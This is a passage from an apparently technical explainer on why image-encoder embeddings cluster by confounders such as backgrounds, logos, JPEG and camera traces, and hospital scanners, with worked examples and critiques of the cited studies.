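In 100 randomly chosen pairs of clusters, the centres were always at least two standard deviations apart, while ImageNet's own categories overlapped much more. That comparison favours the clusters, because k-means selects groups for their compactness. A more convincing check was to start k-means from the centres of the ImageNet categories, which made it easier to keep those categories together. The algorithm still moved the images into groups of images with similar layouts.

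Blue water and grass accompany these categories because people photograph animals where they live. A blue background with a shape in the middle might be enough to produce the sea-creature cluster, even though the cluster could look as if it were based on biology.

### Printed text, people and noise

Text gets into photographs and X-rays for reasons that have little to do with what they depict. Companies paint logos on their trucks, and hospitals mark their scans. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of how such marks affect embeddings. A revised version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand language but relied on people's facial expressions, and researchers use his name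 for models that get the right answer for the wrong reason. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) studied the effect earlier. Most such work concerns models trained with labels.

Kauffmann and colleagues' method, BiLRP, divides the similarity of two images among pairs of regions, one from each image. It measures similarity by the dot product, which multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two embeddings and adds the results. If two X-rays have the embeddings (3, 1) and (2, 1), their dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and 6 of the 7 come from the first number in each embedding.

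The next step is to trace each number back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. Starting from the embedding, LRP splits each unit's value among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, and continues layer by layer down to the image. Say that in one X-ray it assigns 2 of the 3 to a printed label and 1 to the shoulder, and in the other it assigns the whole 2 to a printed label. Multiplying the shares gives 4 for the pair label–label and 2 for shoulder–label. The general formula adds these products over all the numbers Φₖ in the embedding:

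BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′)),

where ⊗ multiplies every region's share in image x by every region's share in image x′. Splitting by proportion is a convention, so a map of this kind is best treated as a lead to test by changing the images.

**Chest X-rays.** To imitate the early months of the pandemic, when COVID-19 scans were scarce, Kauffmann and colleagues combined 2,597 older scans without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a GitHub collection. All 342 positive scans came from GitHub, so any feature that distinguished the two collections was also correlated with the disease. They trained a classifier on embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions.

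The classifier averaged 88.6% accuracy across positive and negative scans. It got every NIH scan right, but its accuracy on the GitHub scans was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the GitHub scans without COVID-19. That is about ten of only 25 such scans, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The BiLRP maps for pairs of COVID-positive scans attributed their similarity to text-like annotations that appeared in both. Any difference between the two collections could explain the accuracy gap, so the evidence that text in particular was responsible comes largely from these maps.

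The evidence is stronger for ordinary photographs because the researchers also changed or selected the images. They compared CLIP with two self-supervised encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, and with a network trained on labels, all using the ResNet-50 architecture. For two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity score came partly from a logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck. For photographs of fish, these three models all relied on the people in the picture and hardly responded to the fish.

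Classifiers trained on these embeddings were then tested on telling apart eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. The table compares their accuracy in per cent on the original test images, on the truck pictures with a logo added to each, and on only the fish pictures with people in them, rebalanced between the kinds of fish.

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish, only with people |
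|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points and hardly affected the other networks. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, while accuracy on the original pictures barely changed, from 85.0% to 85.2%. This is good evidence that text was the cause. The fish results are less clear because the pictures with people may be harder for any network. The label-trained network also lost 2 points on them, and only Barlow Twins' drop of 7.5 points is clearly larger than that.

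**The learning method is partly responsible.** The dataset determines which properties occur together, but encoders given the same truck images relied on different properties. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects arise less from the data than from what each learning method rewards. Captions often repeat text visible in a picture or name the people in it, so text and faces help CLIP match images to captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match crops of the same photograph. In the fish photographs, a person in the middle appears in most crops and is enough to match them, so detecting the fish doesn't improve the training score. The comparison can't fully separate the effects of data and method for CLIP, because it was also trained on a different collection of images from the web.

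**Noise in factory images.** The same paper looked at anomaly detection, where a program learns what normal products look like and flags the ones that differ. A simple detector called D2Neighbors compares the pixels of a new image with those of the most similar defect-free images. On five kinds of product, including bottles and pills, its average F1 score was 0.92 (F1 combines missed defects and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). To see which details the score came from, the researchers rewrote the squared distance as a sum over frequencies,

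‖Δ‖² = Σₖ (vₖ · Δ)²,

where Δ is the difference between two images and the vₖ are wave patterns from coarse to fine. Part of the score came from very fine patterns in the background, which had nothing to do with any defect.

Switching to a better way of shrinking the photographs, one that smooths out fine noise, lowered D2Neighbors' F1 score to 0.80 and raised the share of defects it missed from 4% to 26%. The noise had been adding to every image's distance, and without it many defective products fell below the threshold. D2Neighbors has no trained network, but the F1 score of PatchCore, a detector that compares embeddings of image patches, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring the images first brought both detectors back above 0.9 with either shrinking method. This kind of noise is nearly invisible, as are the traces that cameras and file compression leave.

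Kauffmann and colleagues say they are the first to show that such effects are widespread in unsupervised learning. This is not quite right for anomaly detection, because *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found them in at least some cases for every detector it tested. Kauffmann and colleagues' results on encoders are newer and probably more important, because many other models may use the same encoder and inherit its flaws.

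### When texture or background is part of the concept

Wrinkled skin is arguably part of what makes an elephant an elephant, so a network that groups elephants by their skin has learned something true about them. This argument is reasonable for some categories. A ploughed field seen from the air has no typical outline, and texture is its main recognisable feature. When Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests on five collections of aerial and satellite images, reducing texture lowered performance more than it did for ordinary photographs. In medical images, removing colour lowered performance the most, except for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Doctors also use colour to judge skin and stained tissue, and an encoder that ignored it would be worse.

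The reply only partly holds for elephants. An elephant has the same skin everywhere, so a cluster based on skin texture would still include elephants photographed in a zoo or on a street. But it would also include a close-up of the skin and the cat with an elephant's texture. That hardly matters for sorting safari photographs, though "things with elephant skin" would be a more accurate name for the cluster.

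A property is a confounder when it belongs to the setting or to the way someone collected the images. A simple test is to ask whether the correct label would change if the property did. A garbage truck without its logo is still a garbage truck, and a fish is still a fish when nobody is holding it. The result also depends on the category, so grass is a confounder for "cow" but content for "pasture". The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes Clever Hans behaviour as the use of unintended cues, so someone has to say what they intended before anyone can call a cue wrong.

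Even a legitimate property such as colour can mislead. The suppression tests show that medical networks rely on colour, but not which differences in colour they use. If one laboratory's stain made its slides darker, and that laboratory supplied most of the cancer cases, a network could group the slides by laboratory. Suppressing colour would lower that network's accuracy too.

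## How do camera and file-compression traces change which images are neighbours?

Cameras and JPEG compression leave small regularities in a photograph's pixels. Someone who looks through enough fish photographs will notice the people in them, but probably not that the photographs came from one model of phone or that a website saved them all at the same JPEG quality. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, more heavily at lower quality settings. It often also stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness (chroma subsampling). Cameras differ in their lenses, sensors, and software for removing noise and sharpening edges.

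This kind of pixel-level sign is called a metadata trace, after the metadata in an image file, such as the camera model and exposure time. An encoder doesn't receive the metadata itself, so it can only pick up these settings from the pixels.

### What a simple classifier can find

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 encoders for such traces, 24 of them trained with captions. They processed each ImageNet photograph with a random setting, such as one of six combinations of JPEG quality (75, 85 or 95) and chroma subsampling (on or off). They then trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the embedding alone.

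With some caption-trained encoders, the classifier predicted JPEG setting, sharpening and resizing with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 17%, 33% and 33% for guessing. Self-supervised encoders generally gave the lowest accuracy. Interpolation, the formula that fills in pixels when an image changes size, was the hardest property to predict, but accuracy with the best encoders was still well above chance. The strongest sharpening setting is probably visible, while JPEG quality 85 and 95 are very hard to tell apart by eye.

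Researchers can't change which camera took a photograph, so to study camera traces Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their metadata. A photograph's subject could reveal its camera, since bird photographers use long lenses, so they masked the central 95% of each image and left a frame only a few pixels wide. Encoders could no longer recognise ImageNet categories from what remained. Yet with every caption-trained encoder, the classifier identified which of nine makers produced the camera more than 20% of the time, and with some encoders more than 30%. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. No photographer appeared in both the training and the test pictures.

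Accuracy was higher without the mask. Ramos and colleagues take this as a sign that cameras and subjects are correlated. That seems likely, but an unmasked image also has many more pixels that carry the trace, which could also explain the higher accuracy.

### Neighbours, and 730 pairs of photographs

A classifier can detect a trace that has almost no effect on distances between images, so the trace's effect on neighbours has to be tested separately. For each Flickr photograph, Ramos and colleagues counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours were taken with the same type of camera (smartphone or dedicated camera). The share of same-type neighbours was 70.0% for one of the larger CLIP models, 59.0% for SigLIP, and between 53% and 59% for four encoders trained without captions. Chance would be about 50% if the two types were equally common.

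These photographs had no mask, so part of CLIP's 70% may come from what people photograph. People probably take most pictures of restaurant meals with phones and most pictures of distant birds with dedicated cameras. An encoder that responded only to meals and birds would also place phone pictures near other phone pictures.

To remove this doubt, the researchers took photographs themselves. Their dataset, PairCams, has 730 pairs of photographs, each showing one object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, both without flash and on automatic exposure. If the query is a phone picture of a fountain, the encoder should place the other camera's picture of that fountain closer to it than a picture of any other scene. In one version of the test, the pictures of other scenes come from the same type of camera as the query, and in the other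 they come from the other type. Since every scene was photographed with both types, the two versions can show the same things and differ only in the camera.

All the encoders found the right picture more often when the wrong ones came from a different type of camera than the query. One encoder's score fell from nearly perfect to below 85% when the wrong pictures shared the query's camera type. The difference was largest for the caption-trained encoders.

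The type of camera affects which images are neighbours, even when the subjects are the same. But PairCams does not show that the traces responsible are invisible, because a compact camera from 2008 and a phone from 2022 may well differ visibly in colour and contrast.

### Changing only the match between setting and category

File compression allows tighter control than cameras do, because researchers can save the same photograph at several settings. Ramos and colleagues did this to test k-NN classification on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Each test photograph has one setting, and they compared five ways of choosing settings for the labelled photographs that might become its neighbours.

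- **All-same:** every labelled photograph has the test photograph's setting.
- **All-diff:** every labelled photograph has one other setting.
- **Pos-same:** photographs of the test photograph's own category share its setting, and all others have a different one.
- **Neg-same:** photographs of other categories share its setting, and those of its own category have a different one.
- **Uniform:** each labelled photograph has a random setting.

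Suppose a test photograph of a dog is at a squared distance of 9 from the nearest other dog photograph and 16 from the nearest cat photograph. Suppose also that a difference in JPEG setting adds 10 to any squared distance. The first four arrangements then give these results.

| Arrangement | Squared distance to dog | Squared distance to cat | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | 9 | 16 | dog |
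| All-diff | 19 | 26 | dog |
| Pos-same | 9 | 26 | dog |
| Neg-same | 19 | 16 | cat |

In all-diff, the 10 applies to both animals, so it doesn't change the order of neighbours, just as adding a constant to every squared distance didn't in the t-SNE example. In neg-same, it applies only to the dog, so the cat becomes the nearest neighbour even though the content of each picture hasn't changed.

The measured results fit this pattern. All-diff and uniform usually scored slightly below all-same. A small drop is expected for uniform, because a category with hundreds of photographs will include many with the right setting. Pos-same and neg-same changed accuracy considerably for some encoders and settings, and the direction depended on whether the setting went with or against the category. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly had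 no effect. Caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive and self-supervised encoders the least.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy gap between pos-same and neg-same for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. The gap was 2.7 percentage points for JPEG and 4.2 for resizing, and the network's ordinary k-NN accuracy was 78.2%. These effects are modest, and the arrangement is extreme, since no real collection has every dog at one quality and everything else at another. Ramos and colleagues point out, though, that something close to it could occur for a particular image. Most robustness tests resemble all-diff, with clean training images and altered test images, so they would miss the effect almost entirely.

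### Where the sensitivity comes from

Stojnić and colleagues argue that these traces are shortcuts, like grass or logos, because some categories tend to have certain JPEG settings in the training data. To measure the association, they use Cramér's V,

V = √[χ² / (n(m − 1))],

where n is the number of images and m is the number of categories or the number of settings, whichever is smaller. The quantity χ² compares the count for each combination of category and setting with the count expected if the two were unrelated. It is the sum of (observed − expected)²/expected. V is 0 when there is no association and 1 when it is as strong as possible.

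Suppose 60 of 100 dog images and 40 of 100 cat images are at high quality, and the rest are at low. The expected count for each combination of animal and quality is 50, so χ² is 4 × 10²/50 = 8, and V is √(8/200) = 0.2.

For JPEG settings and categories, V is 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,800 categories and 14 million images. In the example with dogs and cats, these values would correspond to splits of about 52 to 48 and 53 to 47. The true associations may be even weaker, because the ordinary formula gives values above zero even for unrelated properties, about 0.03 and 0.04 in datasets of these sizes. After correcting for this, the association would still be stronger in ImageNet-21k.

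Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to metadata than networks with the same four architectures trained on ImageNet-1k. This is weak evidence for the shortcut explanation, because the two datasets also differ in size and number of categories.

A better test is to create the correlation between compression and category. Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They recompressed every training photograph, using its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, and then trained a ResNet-50 on the result. About 45 categories share each setting, so even at p = 100% the network must still use the image content to tell them apart.

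At p = 0, a classifier could hardly predict the JPEG setting from the embeddings. As p increased, the classifier's accuracy rose and the gap between pos-same and neg-same widened. The network's accuracy on ordinary test photographs did not change noticeably for weak correlations but fell for strong ones. Its accuracy rose on test photographs recompressed in the same way as the training set, so a test set drawn from the same source as the training set would have shown an improvement.

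The network also became better at encoding properties the researchers hadn't planted, including resizing, camera maker and aperture. It seems to have learned to respond to fine pixel patterns in general. The researchers got similar results when they planted resizing instead of JPEG settings, and with vision transformers of two sizes.

The network trained on the original ImageNet encoded more about JPEG settings than the one trained on randomly recompressed images (p = 0), and Stojnić and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet's natural correlations. The comparison isn't quite fair, because random recompression shows the network every setting in every category, which can itself train it to ignore compression. The steady rise in encoded JPEG information as p increases is more convincing evidence that such correlations matter.

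To study camera settings, the researchers used LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. About 40 million images in one version of LAION still have their camera metadata. A program sorted the captions into 6,238 topics, and typical camera settings differed between topics. For example, pictures of football were typically taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

The researchers then built three training sets of 6.4 million images each and trained networks on each set with CLIP's method. The first was a random sample, in which V between topic and camera settings was 0.255. They raised V to 0.396 in the second by taking only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings, and lowered it to 0.166 in the third by evening out the topics. (These values are not comparable with those for ImageNet, because the categories and settings are different.) The network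 trained on the most correlated set was the most distracted by camera type and the worst at recognising categories. The least correlated set tended to give the least distraction and the best recognition. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the camera settings from the embeddings followed no clear pattern.

Selecting images by topic also changes what the network learns about, so this experiment is less well controlled than the one with planted JPEG settings. But topic proportions were broadly similar across the three sets, and two other network designs gave consistent results.

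In every ResNet-50 that Stojnić and colleagues trained, a classifier could predict the metadata well from the output of the second of the network's five blocks of layers, and better from the third. In the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, accuracy then fell in the deeper blocks, so the later layers discard part of the trace. An embedding from a middle layer may therefore depend more on compression than one from the last layer of the same network. When the training images' JPEG settings were deliberately and strongly correlated with their categories, accuracy kept rising through the last block, even for resizing, which had not been correlated with the categories.

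The researchers saved photographs from two ImageNet categories at two JPEG settings each. In a t-SNE plot of embeddings from the ordinary network, the two categories formed separate groups, and the two settings overlapped within each group. At p = 80%, the categories began to mix and the settings began to separate. At p = 100%, the categories were almost completely mixed, and the plot divided by JPEG setting. A t-SNE plot can exaggerate such a division, but the k-NN results, which do not depend on a plot, changed in the same direction.

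If all the images in each category had shared a single setting, the plot would presumably have shown two clean groups, as with the cows on grass and the camels on sand.

### Remedies, and a benefit

Ramos and colleagues noticed that self-supervised encoders, which were the least sensitive, usually train on heavily altered images. Stojnić and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-50 by adding random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring to its training. Blurring removes much of the fine detail that carries the processing traces. The three changes together also reduced the network's sensitivity to cameras.

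Their other remedy works on a finished encoder. It adds one linear layer after the embedding and trains it as follows.

1. Train a classifier to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output.
2. Hold the classifier fixed and adjust the layer so that the classifier's predictions become as uncertain as possible, images with the same setting move apart, and each embedding stays close to the original.
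3. Repeat both steps ten times.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The upper rows give accuracy in per cent, and the last three give gaps in percentage points. The camera gap is the difference between the two versions of the PairCams test.

| | No remedy | Altered training images | Added layer | Both | If no trace remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting predicted | 37.3 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 24.7 | 16.7 |
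| Resizing predicted | 63.4 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 46.9 | 33.3 |
| Camera maker predicted | 23.8 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 11.1 |
| Category by k-NN | 78.2 | 77.3 | 77.2 | 76.5 | – |
| Gap, JPEG | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Gap, resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Gap, camera | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0 |

With both remedies, the classifier could still predict the JPEG setting better than chance, but the setting hardly affected the neighbours any more. k-NN accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The added layer also reduced the effect of resizing and cameras, although it was trained only on JPEG settings. On larger released encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, the layer left category accuracy unchanged or improved it slightly.

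Altered training images probably don't fully explain the differences between encoders. SigLIP is trained without heavily altered images, but it encodes less about JPEG settings than some other caption-trained encoders do.

**Unfamiliar images.** If a network relies on traces specific to its training data, removing those traces should improve its accuracy on other kinds of images. Training on altered images raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 44.2% to 45.0% on photographs with artificial damage such as noise (ImageNet-C), from 34.5% to 37.7% on paintings, toys and other renditions (ImageNet-R), and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. These gains may have little to do with metadata, since a network trained on greyscale pictures has an advantage with sketches. The added layer is better evidence because its training targets only the JPEG setting. It helped in many cases, especially for the encoders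 most sensitive to metadata, but sometimes hurt less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

**Detecting generated images.** Sensitivity to fine pixel patterns can also be useful. Earlier work by other researchers found that CLIP embeddings separate AI-generated images from photographs well. Stojnić and colleagues suspected that metadata sensitivity was part of the reason, so they compared networks that differed in this sensitivity. Their ordinary ResNet-50 detected generated images with an average accuracy of 57.3% across 19 test sets, not far above guessing. Networks trained with strong planted JPEG correlations did better. This supports their explanation but is only indirect evidence about CLIP.

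### Hospitals and scanners

In medicine, the settings and the categories can be correlated without anyone deliberately making them so. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue on glass slides. Each laboratory cuts, stains and scans its slides in its own way, and some hospitals supply more cases of a particular disease than others. Several groups have trained encoders on millions of small patches from such slides.

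Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, ran an experiment resembling neg-same. They trained a linear classifier on embeddings to separate tumour from normal lymph-node patches, using slides from two Dutch hospitals. In the balanced version, each hospital supplied both kinds of patch. In the extreme version, one hospital supplied all the tumour training patches and the other supplied all the normal ones, and the test patches had the opposite arrangement.

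Accuracy fell from above 90% with the balanced data to below chance (50%) with the extreme data. A classifier could fit the extreme training data by separating either tumours or hospitals, so the encoder alone doesn't explain the confusion. But the result does show that the differences between hospitals were easier to use than those between tumours.

In embedding space, a tumour patch was also about as far from the other hospital's tumour patches as from its own hospital's normal patches. Adjusting all the slides to a standard colour, the usual remedy, did not remove the hospital signature. On the lymph-node slides, a linear classifier could still identify the hospital more than 97% of the time for most encoders, so colour is only part of the signature.

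de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, turned this into a score. Their robustness index looks at the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch and divides two totals:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital).

The ratio compares how many of a patch's neighbours share its cancer type with how many share its hospital. If 30 share its cancer type and 40 share its hospital, the ratio is 0.75. De Jong and colleagues used 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five centres. Of the ten publicly available encoders they tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. The lowest score they highlight is 0.74, for Phikon-v2. A linear classifier identified the hospital from Phikon-v2 embeddings 99.3% of the time, but the cancer type only 83.0%.

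When k-NN classification with Phikon-v2 got a patch's cancer type wrong, more than 95% of the closest neighbours responsible for the error came from the same hospital as the patch. Without any hospital effect, the figure would have been 20%.

Neighbours from the same slide share both the cancer type and the hospital, so they count in both totals and pull the ratio towards 1. If de Jong and colleagues had excluded them, the scores below 1 would have been even lower.

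PathoROB, a larger benchmark by some of the same researchers, appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026 and covers 20 encoders and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind much of the work, linear classifiers could identify the hospital an image came from with 88–98% accuracy, and every encoder had some weakness. In one case, a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

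### The same slides on five scanners

Differences between hospitals' patients complicate all of these results. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers, its slides should look different, and an encoder that groups them together may be responding to biology. The PairCams approach works here too. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned the same 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five scanners and compared 14 encoders. Because the patients, tissue and stain were identical, any difference between embeddings of the same slide had to come from the scanner.

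Most of the encoders still produced markedly different embeddings for different scanners, which distorted both the nearest neighbours and the overall arrangement of the slides. Larger and newer encoders were not reliably better.

This barely showed in AUC, the usual accuracy measure, which is based on how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it. AUC mostly stayed similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted. Suppose one scanner raises every patient's probability by 0.1. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a doctor who treats everyone above 0.5 will now treat more people.

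Encoders trained on images with text seemed more robust than the others, both in this comparison and in PathoROB, whereas Ramos and colleagues found the opposite with ordinary photographs. Training with captions therefore does not always make an encoder more sensitive to how an image was made. Thiringer and colleagues suggest that the pathology encoders benefited from more diverse training data. That would fit the shortcut explanation, because a scanner that appears with many kinds of tissue is a poor predictor of any one of them.

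In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of clusters that follow the equipment. They ran k-means on the full Phikon-v2 embeddings of lymph-node patches from five Dutch hospitals and compared the clusters with known labels using the adjusted Rand index. This index measures how well two groupings agree on which pairs of images belong together, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The clusters scored 0.46 against hospital and 0.00 against the presence of a tumour.

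Three of the hospitals used the same model of scanner, and their patches formed a single cluster. The other two used different scanners, and the patches from each formed a separate cluster. This suggests that the scanner, rather than the hospital, is the main cause of the clustering, although five hospitals are too few to be sure.

Filiot and colleagues then trained the encoder further to ignore such differences. The new clusters scored 0.01 against hospital and 0.67 against the presence of a tumour, even though the extra training used no slides from these five hospitals. Across ten encoders, the procedure raised the average PathoROB robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. (All the reported values of this newer index lie below 1, so they can't be compared with the earlier ratio.) *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes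 another approach, training on matched patches of the same tissue with different stains and scanners.

The further training also improved all ten encoders' scores on a standard test of resistance to adversarial perturbations. Virchow2's measured vulnerability fell from 31.1 to 7.7. Hospital signatures and adversarial perturbations may involve some of the same faint patterns, but the extra training could also have improved resistance in other ways.

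## Why do simple features dominate distances between images?

Properties that are easy to compute, perhaps including scanner and camera traces, often account for most of the distance between two images, so the embeddings cluster by those properties. Other properties can have little influence on distances even when the network computes them well. For example, the embeddings of the pathology encoder Phikon-v2 clustered by scanner, although in another test a linear classifier could usually identify the cancer type from them.

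### Shares of the squared distance

Suppose a collection shows cows and camels equally often on grass and on sand. An encoder gives each photograph two numbers, a × g for the ground and b × m for the animal. Here g is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and m is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The squared distance between two photographs is

d² = a²(g − g′)² + b²(m − m′)².

Two photographs drawn at random have different ground half the time. When they do, (g − g′)² is 4, and otherwise it is 0, so it averages 2. The same is true of the animal. The expected squared distance is therefore 2a² + 2b², and ground and animal contribute to it in the ratio a² to b².

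With a = 3 and b = 1, the ground accounts for 90% of the expected squared distance. A cow on grass is 2 away from a camel on grass and 6 away from a cow on sand. With k = 2, k-means separates grass from sand and leaves each cluster half cows and half camels, so the NMI between clusters and animals is 0, even though a classifier that uses only the sign of the animal number is always right. With k = 4, k-means could recover all four combinations, but a real embedding has far too many properties to give every combination its own cluster.

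A feature can also account for a small share of the squared distance because there are many other features. If ten other independent features each vary as much as the animal does, the animal contributes only 1/11 of the expected squared distance, or about 9%.

The expected squared distance between two random embeddings is twice their total variance, so a feature that explains 90% of the variance also accounts for 90% of the expected squared distance.

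### Equal accuracy, unequal variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured these shares in networks that compute several features at once. In their basic experiment, a small network with four hidden layers took a string of zeros and ones as input and had two yes/no outputs, one for each feature. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether four other inputs contained an odd number of ones. The remaining inputs were noise, and the two features were statistically independent. The trained network got both features right on every new input.

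The researchers then fitted a linear regression that predicts the 64 numbers in the last hidden layer from the value of one feature. The share of variance that the feature explains is

R² = 1 − (mean squared prediction error) / (total variance).

*Representation biases*, the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), found that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. The network computes both answers from this layer with a linear classifier, so the gap doesn't reflect a difference in how it uses the two features. The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

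The network did use the low-variance feature. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the typical embeddings with and without a feature and added multiples of it to each embedding. This could flip the network's answer about that feature on every input without changing its answer about the other feature, unless the change along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change than flipping the answer about the easy one. Likewise, in the cow example, the ground number must move by more than 3 to change sign, while the animal number must move by only a little more than 1.

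### Where the gap comes from

Easy features dominate partly because networks usually learn them first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

The other part of the explanation is that a network can represent a complex feature in more ways than a simple one. Consider "exactly one of X and Y is true". A network could use one unit for "X but not Y" and another for "Y but not X", and add the two. The "yes" inputs then sit at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the "no" inputs at (0, 0). Two "yes" inputs can be √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, although each is only 1 away from the "no" inputs. If all four combinations of X and Y are equally common, the yes/no answer explains only a third of the variance in these two units, even though computing that answer is all they do. The best k-means solution with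 k = 2 puts one group of "yes" inputs in its own cluster and merges the other with the "no" inputs.

A network could also subtract "X and Y" from "X or Y", which would separate the "no" inputs from each other instead. To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by every possible pattern of the hard feature's inputs, not just by the answer. A large gap between the two features remained when the network had learned them together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first. Something similar may happen with photographs. An image's average colour is a simple sum over pixels, while recognising a dog requires many intermediate steps, which can spread the variance from that feature over many directions.

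Features present in 10% of the inputs explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues point out that common features receive more training updates. But some of the difference arises because a yes/no feature present in a fraction p of images has variance p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for p = 0.5 and 0.09 for p = 0.1, so at the same scale the rare feature would have 36% as much variance.

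The position effect appeared in transformers that took a string of letters as input and output eight features one after another. Features output earlier generally accounted for more of the variance in the representation just before the output. This effect has no obvious counterpart in an encoder that produces one embedding per image.

The preference for easy features is only a tendency. It was stronger in deeper networks and hardly depended on their width. When training used dropout, which randomly switches off units, some common training algorithms produced networks with a slight preference for the hard feature.

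### Colour and shape in image networks

Lampinen and colleagues made synthetic pictures of single objects, each with one of ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes, and trained image networks to name all three properties. Colour was the easiest to learn and shape the hardest. In plain convolutional networks, colour explained by far the most variance after the network averaged over positions, and its lead was smaller in the last hidden layer.

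ResNets, however, favoured shape, although they too learned colour first. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that this preference comes from an interaction between ResNets' extra connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer unchanged, and the need to combine information from a large area to recognise shape. But ResNets favoured colour and texture when the researchers both added two objects that the network had to ignore and reduced each property to a yes/no label. The yes/no labels alone weakened the preference for shape but did not reverse it.

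In another task, the networks also had to report whether two objects matched in colour, texture or shape. In both kinds of network, these relations explained less variance after averaging than the properties of a single object did. The differences had almost disappeared by the last hidden layer.

Knowing which of two properties is easier is therefore not enough to predict which will dominate the distances in a given encoder. Finding out requires a measurement at the layer that supplies the embedding.

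The pictures were also much simpler than photographs. Lampinen and colleagues cite *Understanding visual feature reliance through the lens of complexity* (Fel, Bethune and colleagues, 2024) as support from a more realistic setting. In that study, a ResNet trained on ImageNet tended to learn simpler features earlier, and these features mattered more to its decisions. This support is useful but not independent, since Lampinen and Hermann co-wrote the paper. The situation was also different, because the simple features mattered more in the ImageNet network, whereas the synthetic tasks made both features equally important by design.

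### What variance-based methods miss

Lampinen and colleagues used PCA to keep only the two directions with the most variance. The network still got the easy feature right every time, but it did no better than guessing on the hard one until they kept at least four directions. t-SNE did better because it emphasises close neighbours, and with one easy feature its plot showed both. With four easy features, a viewer would hardly have noticed the hard one without labels. The researchers expect a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which break embeddings into more interpretable parts. Training penalises squared reconstruction error, and leaving out a feature with 1% of the variance adds very little error.

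The imbalance can also create shortcuts. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished embeddings to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features about equally when both were weak predictors, but mainly on the easy one when both were strong.

Rescaling the embedding so that every direction has the same variance could reduce the dominance of simple features, but Lampinen and colleagues warn that ignoring variance creates a new problem, because many directions contain only noise. In their small network, the two outputs depend on at most two of the 64 directions in the last hidden layer. After rescaling, these two would account for 2/64 of the expected squared distance, or about 3%.

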